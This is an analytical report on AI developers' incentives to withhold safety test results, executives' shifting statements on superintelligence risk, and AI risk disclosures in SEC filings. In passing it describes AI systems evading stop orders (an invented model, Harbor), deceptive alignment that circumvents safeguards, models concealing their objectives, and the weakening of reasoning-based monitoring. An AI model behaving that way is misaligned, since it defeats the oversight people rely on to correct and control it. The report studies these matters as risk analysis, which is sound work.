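| Chance that a developer has a result | Threshold, and credit for silence | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
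|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

As customers become more confident that developers have results, a smaller share of the developers with results hide them, but a silent developer is more likely to be hiding one. Customers' doubt about silent developers also hurts the honest ones. When the probability that a developer has a result (*p*) is 0.5, developers without a result average 50, but customers credit them with only 41.4 because they might be hiding one.

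A company can therefore gain by keeping others unsure whether it ran a test. Suppose Northfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, has privately scored its model Harbor at 20. By staying silent, it earns 24.0 if customers think there is a 90% chance it has a result, and 41.4 if they think the chance is 50%. It could create this doubt by never publishing a list of the tests it runs.

If Northfield can test in secret, it should, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. With *p* at 0.5, developers with results receive an average credit of 58.6, compared with 41.4 for those without. Skipping the test makes sense when outsiders can see whether it took place. If they know that Northfield has a result, withholding it won't help, and a company that expects to score about 20 will be credited with about 20. If Northfield openly declines to test, customers may credit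 it with the average of 50, as long as they don't guess why. It also saves the cost of the test and avoids a finding that might require it to add safeguards under its own safety framework.

Lyon and Maxwell reach a similar conclusion about environmental management systems, the procedures companies use to measure their own pollution. In their economic model, a manager who learns of a failure would rather not have such a system, because having one makes it harder to plead ignorance. They cite a 2000 study by Magali Delmas, which found that many American companies declined to adopt the international standard for these systems because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. The model leaves out the systems' other benefits, including better internal control.

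Outsiders can weaken a company's incentive to hide results without seeing the results. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye modelled investors who sometimes find out whether a company has received information. The more likely investors are to find out, the lower the company's threshold for disclosure. By the same reasoning, if an evaluator confirmed only that Northfield had tested Harbor for evasion of human control, Northfield would face pressure to publish the score.

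Investors may react differently to a company's silence depending on why they think it is silent. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) modelled this in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*. In their model of a share market, shares trade below the company's expected cash flows when disclosure is costly and investors know that the manager is informed. Shares can trade above expected cash flows when investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything.

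### When critics punish partial disclosure

Campaigners often respond to selective disclosure by exposing it. Lyon and Maxwell built their model of greenwash to study how companies react to this threat. In the model, a company has two activities, and each is either an environmental success or a failure. The manager learns each outcome with some probability and can publish or withhold it, but cannot lie. If the company reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If the activist finds that the manager was hiding a failure, it penalizes the company through a campaign. The activist does not punish companies simply for failing or for saying nothing.

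The threat matters only to a company that knows it has one success and one failure. It can publish both, publish only the success or publish nothing. The table shows the company's value in each case, using illustrative figures. A success is worth 100 and a failure nothing, and the manager has a 50% chance of learning each outcome. The public expects 80% of the strong company's activities to succeed and 30% of the weak company's. The penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is either zero or 60.

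| What the company publishes | Strong company, no penalty | Strong company, penalty of 60 | Weak company, no penalty | Weak company, penalty of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the success | 167 | 120 | 118 | 70 |
| Nothing | 133 | 127 | 35 | 35 |

Without a penalty, both companies do best by publishing only the success. The penalty makes this unattractive, so the weak company publishes both outcomes and the strong company publishes neither. The public expected failures from the weak company anyway, and its one success is valuable news. When the strong company publishes nothing, its good reputation leads the public to assume that it probably doesn't know its results yet and that they will probably be good. Publishing the failure would destroy that assumption, and publishing the success would add little to it.

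Lyon and Maxwell warn that public attacks on greenwash may cause some companies to "clam up". This is most likely for companies with good prospects but incomplete knowledge of their own impact. Better internal measurement reduces the problem, because a company that is known to measure everything cannot easily claim ignorance. When everyone knows that the manager is fully informed, the company discloses everything.

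Some evidence supports the part of the theory about weak companies. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports. A later study by Reid and Toffel found that shareholder resolutions did more to prompt carbon disclosure in environmentally sensitive industries than in others. Neither finding shows strong companies going silent. The activist in the theory also follows a fixed rule, whereas real campaigners could change tactics and start attacking silent companies.

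A well-regarded AI developer with patchy tests resembles the strong company. If critics attack its system card for omissions, its lawyers have a good argument for a shorter card next time. Critics could reduce the incentive to disclose less by criticising missing reports at least as severely as incomplete ones.

### How people respond to silence and false claims

All these theories assume that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the receiver knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious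 enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Even a minority of trusting people can stop the unravelling. Suppose that disclosure is free and every developer has a result, but a quarter of customers assume that a silent developer is average, with a score of 50, while the rest reason correctly. If developers care about the average opinion of their customers, every developer with a score below 20 will stay silent.

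People rarely get repeated feedback on how they interpret AI developers' silence about safety. Buyers of a bad used car soon discover their mistake, but most people never see the results a developer withheld, and they would learn very late if they had to wait for a rare catastrophe. The laboratory result therefore gives some reason to expect the public to trust silence about catastrophic risk too much. Regulators and specialist journalists, who read many system cards, may judge that silence more accurately.

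People may react more strongly when they catch a company in an outright falsehood. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company, PWXL. Half read that the company claimed to use AI, and half that it claimed not to. Participants then imagined falling ill and receiving less coverage than they expected, and learned whether the company had really used AI to calculate that coverage. Finally, they rated the company from 1 to 7.

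| What the company claimed and did | Attitude to the company | Willingness to renew | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but didn't | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it didn't use AI, and didn't | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |
| Said it didn't use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared honest and lying companies that had made the same claim. Among companies that denied using AI, the one that lied scored 1.27 points lower on attitude than the honest one, a large difference. Among companies that claimed to use AI, the two scored almost the same. The researchers concluded that consumers punish companies for falsely denying that they use AI but not for falsely claiming to use it, and suggested that people have come to expect exaggeration about AI.

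The data look different if one compares companies whose actual use of AI was the same. Among companies that used AI, denying it lowered the attitude score by 0.37 points. Among companies that did not, falsely claiming to use it lowered the score by 0.95 points, so on this comparison the false claim did more harm than the false denial. The honest company that used AI was already unpopular, probably because participants disliked having software calculate a disappointing payment, so a company that falsely claimed to use AI had little room to score lower than the honest one.

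The experiment was about the use of AI, and customers may judge lies about AI's dangers differently. Every participant also learned the truth within minutes. A company deciding whether to hide a test result would have to weigh the anger it might face against the chance that nobody finds out.

### Good reasons to withhold

A company can also have reasons for silence that its customers would accept. The most obvious is that some information would help attackers, such as the transcripts of a test in which Harbor gave useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. This concern doesn't justify hiding that Harbor failed the test. Northfield could publish the failure and the safeguards it added while keeping the transcripts private.

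Security can justify withholding details of how a developer protects its systems. An intruder could use information about where Northfield stores Harbor's weights and which behaviour sets off its alarms. A company may also need to keep a flaw secret while its engineers fix it, but this justification ends once they have.

Trade secrets are harder to judge. Dye's 1985 paper defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure could alter a company's future earnings. A training method fits this definition because rivals could copy it, and so does an embarrassing safety result, because customers might leave. The usual argument for protecting trade secrets is that companies would invest less in research if competitors could copy the results. That argument applies to the training method but hardly at all to the embarrassing result, so a company that calls a document proprietary has not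 yet given a good reason for withholding it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) proposes a theory of selective disclosure that covers both kinds of information.

A company may withhold a result because it is still preliminary. If Harbor evades a stop order in 2 of its first 20 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32% (a 95% confidence interval), and the cause might be a fault in the test. A careful researcher would want to repeat the experiment before announcing the result. But if Northfield is about to release Harbor, waiting means that customers would start using the model before they heard about a possible fault. A fair policy would hold good and bad results to the same standard, so a company that advertises 20 successful trials should not wait for 200 before reporting a failure.

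## How do AI companies describe the risks of superintelligence?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so companies can't test one and describe its dangers through forecasts, opinions and lessons from weaker systems. Outsiders therefore seldom have a withheld test result to compare with a company's public statements. They can still compare an executive's statements from different years, or compare them with what a colleague told a different audience.

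Very little research has systematically examined how AI companies describe the risks of superintelligence. *Unmitigated?* (2026) estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risks at all, but most of those companies use AI rather than build frontier models. Two other sources focus on developers. De and colleagues closely read 75 company documents, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collects statements by companies and their executives. Neither counts how often a company discusses superintelligence, or records whether each statement gives a probability or explains how the harm would happen. Most claims that a company now talks less or more about extinction therefore rest on selected quotations.

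### What 75 documents show

De and colleagues chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because of their chatbots' market share. They left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), took the top 25 results for each company and excluded marketing material. They completed the collection by July 2025. It consists of 38 updates on policies and committees, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research documents.

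The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language gives some people authority and others duties. Two of them developed labels using samples of the documents, and one of the two then applied those labels to the whole collection. The researchers also looked for metaphors, omissions and alternative readings.

The main finding on responsibility is that the companies wrote a lot about preventing harm but left unclear who is accountable after it happens. They divided the work of prevention among many groups. Google placed developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", asked governments and civil society for guidance, and warned users not to trust a system more than it deserves. OpenAI called for cooperation between policymakers and AI providers. Someone injured after following a chatbot's advice could not tell from these statements who would have to explain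 the failure or pay for it.

The companies asked for some oversight, with conditions. They supported independent evaluations and public reporting of test results. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments against hasty changes to liability law, which "might place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". Google also argued that self-regulation, alone or shared with government, works best for the vast majority of problems. It made an exception for uses of AI that could transform society, which would presumably include superintelligence, because leaving decisions about them to companies would be "undemocratic".

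The documents mentioned extreme risks, including terrorists making biological weapons and systems acting against their designers' intentions. Google described deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises that its aims conflict with human instructions and deliberately gets around safeguards. The companies compared their safety work to monitoring nuclear power stations and flight-testing aircraft, and presented it as never finished. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it therefore had to release models gradually and learn from their use. De and colleagues observe that such language gives a company room to fail. The language is also accurate, and a company that claimed otherwise would be misleading people more seriously.

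This kind of reading can show how a text works, for example that a sentence promises an effort without naming anyone accountable for the result, but it cannot show why the company wrote it that way. Anthropic said it wanted "surgical" rules because burdensome ones would discredit the regulation needed to prevent a catastrophe. That statement could be lobbying for lighter rules or a sincere strategy for preserving support for regulation. Such readings are also difficult to refute, because a company can be seen as building its authority if it welcomes regulation and as resisting control if it objects.

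The researchers acknowledge that they saw no internal documents, covered only three companies and cannot generalise from their readings. The study's seven search words do not include "superintelligence", "catastrophe" or "extinction", so the collection cannot show how much of a company's writing concerns these subjects. It also excludes articles that executives published under their own names elsewhere, which contain some of their strongest warnings.

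### Companies and their leaders

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, includes executives' remarks in its index of AI companies. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of its 37 indicators, on extreme-risk transparency, assesses how far a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they discuss the danger analytically and with evidence. The criteria are how often, how specifically and how prominently they discuss it. Blogs, testimony, interviews and signed statements count as evidence, while technical papers, model cards and safety frameworks do not, because other indicators cover them.

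The institute often describes the company's communication and its leaders' remarks separately, and the two can differ sharply.

| Company | Company communication | Leaders' remarks | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the most consistent and proactive | Warnings have become sharper | B+ |
| OpenAI | Sometimes discusses extreme risks | Altman has become slightly more optimistic | B− |
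| Google DeepMind | No separate finding in 2026; "rarely" in the previous edition | DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews; Google's do not | B− |
| Meta | Long muted, with more emphasis on catastrophe since 2025 | The same, after a change of leadership | D+ |
| xAI | Does not discuss extreme risks | Elon Musk has warned of them for years | D |
| DeepSeek | Researchers and policy staff engage a little more | The chief executive rarely speaks in public | D− |

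Seven outside reviewers graded extreme-risk transparency only as part of a group of ten indicators. The group also includes the publication of instructions given to models and positions on legislation.

The finding on Meta shows how fragile such assessments can be. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Meta and its leaders rarely addressed extreme risks. In the new edition, the institute credits Meta for a fuller safety framework, although the indicator's definition excludes safety frameworks. Meta's public statements also changed partly because different people were making them. The institute now quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence work, on engineered biological weapons, but he co-wrote that warning before he joined the company. It also drops the remarks of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who had called talk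 of existential risk "complete B.S." and who left in November 2025.

Other entries have similar problems. The institute's main evidence that DeepSeek is engaging more with existential risk is a conference speech by one of its researchers, Chen Deli, who predicted that AI would end human work and shake society. Mass unemployment is a serious danger, but it isn't extinction. DeepSeek may also have little choice about its silence. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to speak to the media without approval. In the index's summary for xAI, the institute criticizes the leadership's "reassuring public messaging". That is an odd description of Musk, who told jurors at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against Altman that AI could kill everyone.

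The indicator rewards agreement as well as openness. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, calls warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics" and says they help large companies obtain rules that shut out smaller ones. If he believes this, he is being candid, but he cannot score well on a measure that rewards recognising the danger. The institute also has a position in the debate. It organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and it counts support for that statement in the same group of indicators. The collected quotations are more useful than the verdicts, as long as readers remember that the institute chose them.

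### One sentence in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, said in a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the statement.

The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories by company includes Altman and two colleagues from OpenAI's board and founding team, and chief executive Demis Hassabis and two other leaders of Google DeepMind. It also includes four of Anthropic's founders, among them Dario Amodei, and two co-founders of xAI. It names nobody from Meta or DeepSeek.

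The signatories agreed on very little beyond the importance of the risk. The sentence they signed gives no probability or date, does not explain how AI might cause extinction, and calls for no specific action, so signing it required nothing of a company. Its brevity allowed people who disagreed about all these matters to sign it together and made it hard for governments to dismiss the subject.

The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. By June 2026, six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed it, but none of those companies' leaders had. Among the nine companies in the index, the only leader to sign was Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai. The missing signatures don't prove that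 the 2023 warning was insincere, since someone can take the risk of extinction seriously and still think a ban would increase it. They do show that there is much less agreement on a statement that would stop the signatories' own work.

### Altman, from 2015 to 2026

Altman has spoken about the risks of superintelligence for longer than most executives, and his emphasis has changed more than once. The table's entries up to early 2026 come from *An International Agreement* and the index, and the last two come from The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

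| Date | Occasion | What Altman said |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Blog post | Superintelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| January 2023 | Interview | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| May 2023 | Senate testimony | Congress should introduce federal licences and outside audits |
| May 2025 | Congressional testimony | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership |
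| 2025 | Essay, "The Gentle Singularity" | Living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable" |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms" |
| 14 September 2026 | Post on X | AI could go very badly if people lose control of it, or if one person or company gains too much power |
| 30 November 2026 | Post on X | "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" |

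The two appearances before Congress come close to a reversal, because a licence is a form of government approval. The change in how Altman described the danger is less clear. In November 2025, a few months after "The Gentle Singularity", OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that nobody should deploy one without being able to control it. Read alone, Altman's essay would have given a calmer impression than his company's recommendations.

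The Future of Life Institute quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". He went on to say that in the meantime there would be great companies. The full remark sounds more like a dark joke than a considered forecast, and critics who omit the ending are themselves disclosing selectively. The blog post from the same year is better evidence of what he thought.

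The institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, so its judgement that Altman had become slightly more optimistic predates his later warnings. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to NDTV Profit, they argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. They proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing successive thresholds of ability. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI promised to publish its own figures over time. In *The Gentle Singularity* Altman had trusted society to adapt, but he now wanted to limit how much change it would have to adapt to.

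### Amodei and "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's warnings have been more consistent. The Future of Life Institute records that he told Congress in 2023 that AI could help people create biological weapons within two to three years. In 2025 he repeatedly predicted that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he doubted whether humanity was mature enough to handle the power it was about to receive.

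In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slowing AI development. He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, researchers had warned that such systems could become hard to monitor and control.

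Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, led with Anthropic's delay in training its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted it. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days, as an experiment it might extend.

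In the sequel, Amodei also argues against stopping altogether. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

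Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, replies that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence. He argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, which would require an international agreement because the United States is not that far ahead of China. He wants developers to pause first and then negotiate. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. A modest delay could matter a great deal if alignment is within reach, as Amodei believes, but even 90 days would be much too short if it takes as long as Lifland expects.

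Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the same complaint more impatiently. He had compared the September essay's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the sequel, he changed the reduced speed from 50 km/h to 85.

### Google and Meta

Executives at the same company can give opposite impressions of AI risk at about the same time. Hassabis has called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous", and he told the interviewer Lex Fridman that it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, which owns DeepMind, told a 2025 summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". In an interview with Fridman, he praised how recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow down, could speed up creative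 work. When Pichai wrote about risk for the 2026 summit in India, he discussed unequal access to technology, changes to jobs and the need for "rules of the road".

Meta's executives spent years arguing against fears that AI could cause human extinction. Nick Clegg, its former president of global affairs, compared the discussion to a moral panic. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was less dismissive. He said in 2024 that the people most worried about biological weapons had a point, and that he lay awake worrying that a hostile government or an untrustworthy company might control a very powerful AI. He gave less weight to the possibility that the AI itself might deceive people, which he placed among "longer-term theoretical risks".

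### Recurring devices

These statements share several habits of language. None of them is dishonest in itself, but each can make a risk harder to judge.

AI companies and their leaders sometimes describe disturbing outcomes in mild terms. In its November 2025 recommendations, OpenAI defined safety as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", where the negative impacts would include human extinction. OpenAI used the word "catastrophic" in the next sentence, so the mild definition did not hide much. Musk's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" is vaguer, because he could mean anything from a severe recession to the death of everyone. In an interview reported by Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman described the loss of human agency by saying that he did not want to be a Labrador, which makes the prospect sound rather comfortable.

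Executives also tend to mention danger and benefit together. Hassabis compared AI with nuclear energy, saying that "it can be used for good, but it could also be terribly destructive". OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that keeping people in control was both the reason to build AI and the reason to limit it. A company may well believe that the benefits justify some risk, and readers should hear about both. But to weigh them, a company would also have to explain how large a chance of disaster the benefits could justify, and who should decide.

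AI companies also tend to describe the risk as a future one or as one that other people pose. Zuckerberg did both. Amodei also directs attention to other people's AI when he argues about authoritarian states, though he writes at length about his own company's models as well. Claims about the timing of a risk can go out of date quickly. Two years after Zuckerberg called deception theoretical, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives.

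AI companies most often describe the risks in general terms, without giving a mechanism or a probability. Google has written that AI's evolving abilities create potential for "misapplication, misuse, and unintended or unforeseen consequences", which is true of almost any invention. Amodei has suggested that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Lifland had to infer which choices he meant, and "very small" could mean one chance in twenty or one in a million.

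The Future of Life Institute reports that Amodei gives a probability of roughly 25% to catastrophic outcomes. "Catastrophic" can mean much less in Californian law than in an essay about the future of humanity, and without a definition and a date, nobody will be able to check whether he was right. The estimate is not extreme by the standards of the field. *An International Agreement* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

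Executives are more willing to put dates on predictions about AI's abilities than on predictions about its dangers. Altman said in India that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. Amodei is 90% to 95% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses" will exist within ten years. Dated predictions of danger are rare, but his 2023 warning about biological weapons gave a timeframe of two to three years.

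Northfield, the invented developer, could describe one belief in either of two ways:

- **With all four devices (invented):** "Advanced AI will bring extraordinary benefits, along with challenges that society will need to navigate in the years ahead."
- **With none of them (invented):** "We think there is a 5% chance that by 2035 a model of ours will escape our control and kill more than a million people. Our main reason is that we can't tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will do so in use."

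The second version is much more informative, but it may imply more precision than Northfield has. If its staff gave answers between 0.1% and 40%, publishing that range and explaining the disagreement would be more honest than going back to the first version.

### Why the statements changed

The simplest explanation for the warnings of late 2026 is new evidence. Altman and Amodei both became more insistent in September, after OpenAI's models were involved in a security incident that summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reports that Brockman is concerned that reading models' written reasoning, a common way to monitor them, may work less well as they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Rival companies that learn the same bad news should change their tone at the same time, as these two did. The two companies may also have been reacting to each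 other, since each would find it easier to call for restraint once the other had.

Evidence explains the calmer tone of 2025 less well. Several developers were adding safeguards against biological misuse that year, so the signs of danger were growing while Altman wrote more calmly. His stated reason was that society "is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". Two and a half years of ChatGPT without a catastrophe might have persuaded him of that, but it would be weak evidence about far more capable systems.

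Altman may have changed his mind, perhaps twice. In November 2026 he wrote that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position" for him to be excited about, which sounds like he was describing a change. Outsiders cannot check this without private records from the time. Wang's case suggests some caution about inferring beliefs from public remarks. Before joining Meta, he wrote that rogue actors could use superintelligence to attack critical infrastructure. As a Meta executive, he said the company needed to be responsible because people would not otherwise trust it with a personal AI. His beliefs may have stayed the same while his job changed, though two remarks on different subjects are weak evidence either way.

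Amodei published his second essay only eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which does not fit the prediction that investor pressure makes a company quieter about danger when it sells shares. Investors may have more influence on what companies do than on what they say. Reuters treated the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended as a sign of investor pressure, although competition between developers would produce the same gap. Altman rejects that explanation for OpenAI. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he insists that safety and not business pressure must determine the company's pace, but only its conduct can confirm that it follows this principle.

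Politics could explain the difference between Altman's two appearances before Congress. He asked for licensing in 2023, under President Biden, and opposed government approval in 2025, under President Trump, whose administration was much less interested in regulating AI. A company that wanted influence in both periods had reason to change its message. But Trump was still president when Altman called for limits in November 2026, so the change of government cannot explain that call.

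Differences between statements are easier to attribute to the audience when the statements were made around the same time rather than years apart. Hassabis and Pichai have access to much of the same evidence, but Hassabis speaks mostly as a scientist and Pichai as the head of a public company that sells AI products. They may also disagree. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, offers a cleaner comparison because the company and the facts are the same. It points out that Anthropic listed its training delay among the risks to its business when addressing prospective investors in October, and that Amodei presented the delay to the public as a safety measure in November. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a delay can protect the public and cost shareholders money.

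OpenAI's shift between 2023 and 2025, when it stopped asking for licences and softened its tone, remains the hardest to explain. A change of belief or a change of political strategy would have produced the same public statements. Internal messages from those years could distinguish between the two explanations if they showed whether Altman's private estimate of the danger fell along with his public one.

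## What do companies tell investors about AI risk?

Companies usually keep internal messages private, but those that sell shares to the public must publicly disclose their risks, and investors can sue if the disclosures mislead them. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have filed these disclosures for years. Anthropic published its first in October 2026, so readers can now compare what it tells investors with what it tells everyone else.

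### What the forms require

Every year, a company with shares on a US exchange files a Form 10-K with the SEC, describing its business (Item 1), risks (Item 1A), lawsuits and finances. A company files a Form S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. Most of the S-1 is a prospectus, the document investors are supposed to read before they buy. It contains much of the same information as a 10-K, and in it the company also explains how it will use the money from the sale and who will control the company afterward.

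The same SEC rule governs risk factors in both forms. Companies must discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and explain how each one affects the company or its shares. A factor is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it in a decision. The SEC discourages warnings that would fit any business. If the list runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front. Smaller listed companies may leave risk factors out of a 10-K.

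Companies do not have to say how likely each risk is or what they are doing about it. SEC staff have long told companies to describe their precautions elsewhere in the document, because a reassuring sentence can cancel the warning before it.

### Why risk factors read as they do

When a share price collapses, shareholders often sue, claiming that the company hid the danger. A published warning is one of the company's best defences, and a 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies if meaningful warnings accompany them. Omitting a warning may lead to a lawsuit, so lawyers have good reason to add warnings and little reason to delete unnecessary ones, which take up only a paragraph each. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 13 pages of risk factors in recent annual reports by the Fortune 500, the largest American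 companies by revenue.

Shareholders cannot lose more than the price of their shares, which helps explain why companies tell investors so little about harm to the world. Suppose Northfield, the invented developer, sells shares at $100 and has a 1% chance of an accident that would bankrupt it. The expected loss is $1 per share, whether the accident wipes customers' files or kills a million people.

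The risk of extinction might barely affect share prices, because an investor who expected AI to kill everyone would have little reason to prefer cash to shares. According to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures with real financial consequences.

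Most risk factors are written with "could" or "may", which suits events that haven't happened. Companies also use this wording for events that have, because an admission may help a plaintiff or frighten a customer, and a general warning needs no revision after a second incident. Northfield, for example, warned in its prospectus that its models "may" fail to follow instructions, although Harbor had already evaded 14 of 200 stop orders in a test. An accurate warning would begin with the test and use "may" only for whether customers will see the same behaviour. American courts have sometimes found that a purely hypothetical warning can mislead investors when the event has already occurred.

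### What 30,000 annual reports contain

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University collected the 10-Ks for the financial years 2020 to 2024, about 7,000 a year. They searched them for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot", and found 50,700 different sentences about AI. They checked 385 matches by hand, and two had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how many relevant sentences the search missed.

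The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in the filings for 2020 to over 43% in those for 2024. Most of the growth came after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only about a quarter of companies mentioned AI in the section on their business, and 26% of all companies named it as a risk without mentioning it there.

The Maastricht researchers suggest that the SEC's action against AI washing may explain the difference. Companies now risk a penalty for boasting about their AI, but generally not for warning about AI. Other causes are also plausible. A bank that doesn't use AI can still lose money to criminals who do, and lawyers copy one another's warnings.

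The 43% probably understates disclosure among companies that had to list their risks, because it is a share of all filings, including those of smaller companies that are allowed to omit risk factors. But a company counted as disclosing AI risk even if it gave the subject only one sentence. In 2024, companies averaged 2.7 different sentences on AI risk.

The researchers read the 2024 filings of 50 companies to find out what AI risks they were warning about. They chose the ten largest American technology companies, 20 companies at random, and another 20 that had named AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers independently labelled 444 sentences by type of risk. They agreed in 82% to 95.5% of cases, depending on the category, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

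Legal risk was the most common subject, followed by competition. The ten technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risk, such as new regulation and disputes over intellectual property, and 11 on competition, including the huge investments that AI requires. They averaged 8 on societal risk, the researchers' category for discrimination, privacy, misinformation, misuse and system failures.

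The large technology companies often attributed social harms to third parties, such as people who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data, and rarely acknowledged their own part in developing the systems. Meta, for example, told investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use AI. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an infrastructure fund, was blunter about the technology than most of the companies that build it. It wrote that neither its sponsor nor the businesses it invests in could "fully validate" how AI turns inputs into outputs.

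This finding rests on the researchers' reading of a small sample. They don't report how many sentences shifted responsibility to a third party, and blaming a third party can be accurate. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the criminal is responsible. The developer shares responsibility if it knew its safeguards were weak, and an investor would want to hear about both the fraud and the weak safeguards.

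The researchers also criticise companies for saying little about their precautions. The SEC is partly responsible for this, because its staff ask companies to keep descriptions of precautions out of the risk factors.

None of the 444 sentences dealt with job losses or environmental damage from AI, or with dangerous capabilities (those that could enable mass harm). The omission of dangerous capabilities is hardest to explain at Alphabet, one of the ten technology companies, because its subsidiary Google DeepMind had already published a safety framework with thresholds for them. Alphabet may have judged that these capabilities posed no material risk to a company of its size. That judgement could satisfy the SEC's rule and still leave investors unaware of a danger that the company's own researchers were preparing for.

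### What 200 large companies acknowledge

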